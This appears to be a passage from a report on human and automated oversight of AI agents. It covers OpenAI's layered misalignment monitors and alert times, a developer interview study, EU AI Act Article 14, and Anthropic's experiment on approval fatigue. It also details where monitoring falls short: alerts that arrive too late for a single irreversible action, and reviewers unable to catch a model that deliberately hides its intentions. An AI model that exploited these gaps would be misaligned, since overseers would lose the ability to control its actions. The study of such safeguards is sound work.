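AI companies also need to monitor models that run in training and testing without a user present. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers that come before any human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. Each layer passes suspicious activity to a more thorough one that uses more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical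 capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Che and Mierendorff's model, this is proof search with a deadline. The model recommends proof search for a wide range of beliefs when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

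OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. But the earlier steps can take up to an hour, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions. Such alarms can therefore limit damage that builds up gradually, but they come too late to stop a single irreversible action, which only a sandbox or a check beforehand can prevent.

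Monitors can also alert ordinary users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in unexpected ways during internal use. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and prompt the user to look more closely. Following the whole session means the monitor can detect a series of steps that together break a rule, even if each looks harmless.

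### How developers check agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used software agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The study therefore shows how some heavy users work, but not how common each habit is.

The developers set limits on the agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agents at work. When they did, they mostly skimmed the logs or relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They also put more effort into reviewing higher-stakes work, as the search rule recommends. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

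To save time, developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts can fail. An agent may depart from its plan, and the laboratory study of silent defects showed that tests catch only the faults they cover.

Developers also felt they had to reread all the code after each correction because the agent might have changed other parts. This supports Luo and Ding's assumption that each check covers everything written so far. That assumption is why they recommend early checks with growing gaps between them.

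Planning with the agent is an early check, and errors tend to occur early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In half of them, the error occurred within roughly the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the log partway through could often have found the problem. However, an AI model did the analysis, which covered only failed runs and so does not show how often successful runs contain similar warning signs.

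Many organizations ration review more simply, by keeping tasks short. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. A limit on steps guarantees regular checks but doesn't account for risk, even though one deletion needs more attention than ten file searches.

### What EU law requires

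Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Most coding agents fall outside this category. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias, interpret outputs and override or reverse them. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

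The article requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy but does not specify which outputs people should check, how many, or for how long, so companies could meet its wording with very different amounts of review. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules are written with little regard for whether overseers can realistically meet them at every decision.

The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1%. Requiring both to agree would also reject more true matches, so the rule makes sense where a wrong identification is worse than a missed one.

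### Should people still approve individual actions?

The strongest evidence against routine approval comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the model in auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the closest thing to a published measurement of how reviewers tire of approving agents' actions, although habit may explain the drop equally well.

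Adding a person after the model would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the model missed.

Approval also takes a lot of time for each danger it catches. Suppose one in 1,000 of the boundary requests in OpenAI's illustration is dangerous, and a person spends five seconds on each request. Reviewing all 720 would take an hour, and at the testers' rate, the person would catch about 0.1 dangerous actions in that time, or one every ten hours. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that agents produce more code than people can thoroughly check, so some of the review has to be automatic.

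The testers in the experiment, however, were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

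Mitchell and colleagues instead attribute people's poor performance to how the companies have designed agents. They think the current design wears reviewers out and erodes their skills, and that better design could make human oversight effective. They recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them regain their understanding of the task. They also recommend that employers rotate reviewers, preserve their expertise and train them to notice fatigue. They warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself when people's responses to the system become training data.

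The dispute depends partly on whether people review actions more accurately when they see only a few well-chosen ones. Anthropic's testers had to judge a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, and people tend to miss things in that situation. A user who is asked about only three of 10,000 actions would be less tired and have more reason to look closely. Nobody appears to have tested how many dangerous actions people catch under those conditions.

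Earlier evidence on code review can also be read both ways. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes later reversed did not rise when the load on each reviewer doubled. Some of the company's earlier review may have been unnecessary, or reviewers may have kept up their standards by taking longer.

A third option is to restrict what agents can do, so that fewer actions need any judgment. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers declare in advance which actions an application's agents may take and where a person must approve. Separate software then enforces these limits, whatever the agents decide. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users have to leave auto mode or run such a command themselves. A limit works without anyone's attention, but it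 also blocks the rare prohibited action that would have been useful.

The companies do not recommend relying on automatic review alone. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer offers no guarantee and cannot be expected to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The evidence for replacing routine approval with automatic checks is much stronger than the evidence for removing people from rare, serious decisions.

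### Current practice and the four decisions

Both companies choose which actions to check mainly by what an action could damage, which is sensible, but this leaves a large group of actions unchecked. Actions inside the sandbox never reach OpenAI's reviewing model, so its reviews can't be used to estimate how often those actions are faulty. Random audits could provide that estimate. OpenAI does audit current internal traffic as one way of testing its monitoring system.

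Reviewers get less help with what to look for. Anthropic's model works from more than 20 rules about what to block and also considers whether the user authorized the action, while a person at a permission prompt has to work out what could make a command dangerous. When the model in Codex refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, which a human reviewer could also use to decide what to check first.

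The rules for when an agent must stop and call a person use fixed limits, regardless of how busy the person is. Claude Code's limits are three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million attempts, so three straight refusals are a strong sign of trouble or of a repeated misunderstanding. The 20-refusal limit is less informative, because an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 actions on average. Codex avoids this problem by interrupting the agent after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews.

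The timing of current reviews closely matches what models of optimal attention recommend. Automatic review happens before a risky action, which is essential if nobody can undo the action. Users also scrutinize plans before the agent has done much work. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan has a fault.

To judge the allocation more exactly, a company would need several figures that no developer appears to publish, including how often agents attempt dangerous actions in ordinary use and how much harm a typical fault does. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, but such a scale only ranks harms. To apply the search rule, a company would need to know how many harms of grade 3 are as bad as one of grade 7.

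The human detection rate per minute is also unknown, because the testers' 13.6% is a rate per request. A person who looks for two seconds should catch less than one who looks for a minute. Anthropic could estimate the rate by repeating the experiment with randomly assigned minimum viewing times. If people caught nearly twice as many dangerous commands with twice the time, slowing them down at a few important requests would be worthwhile. If the extra time made no difference, they would need better information about the command instead.
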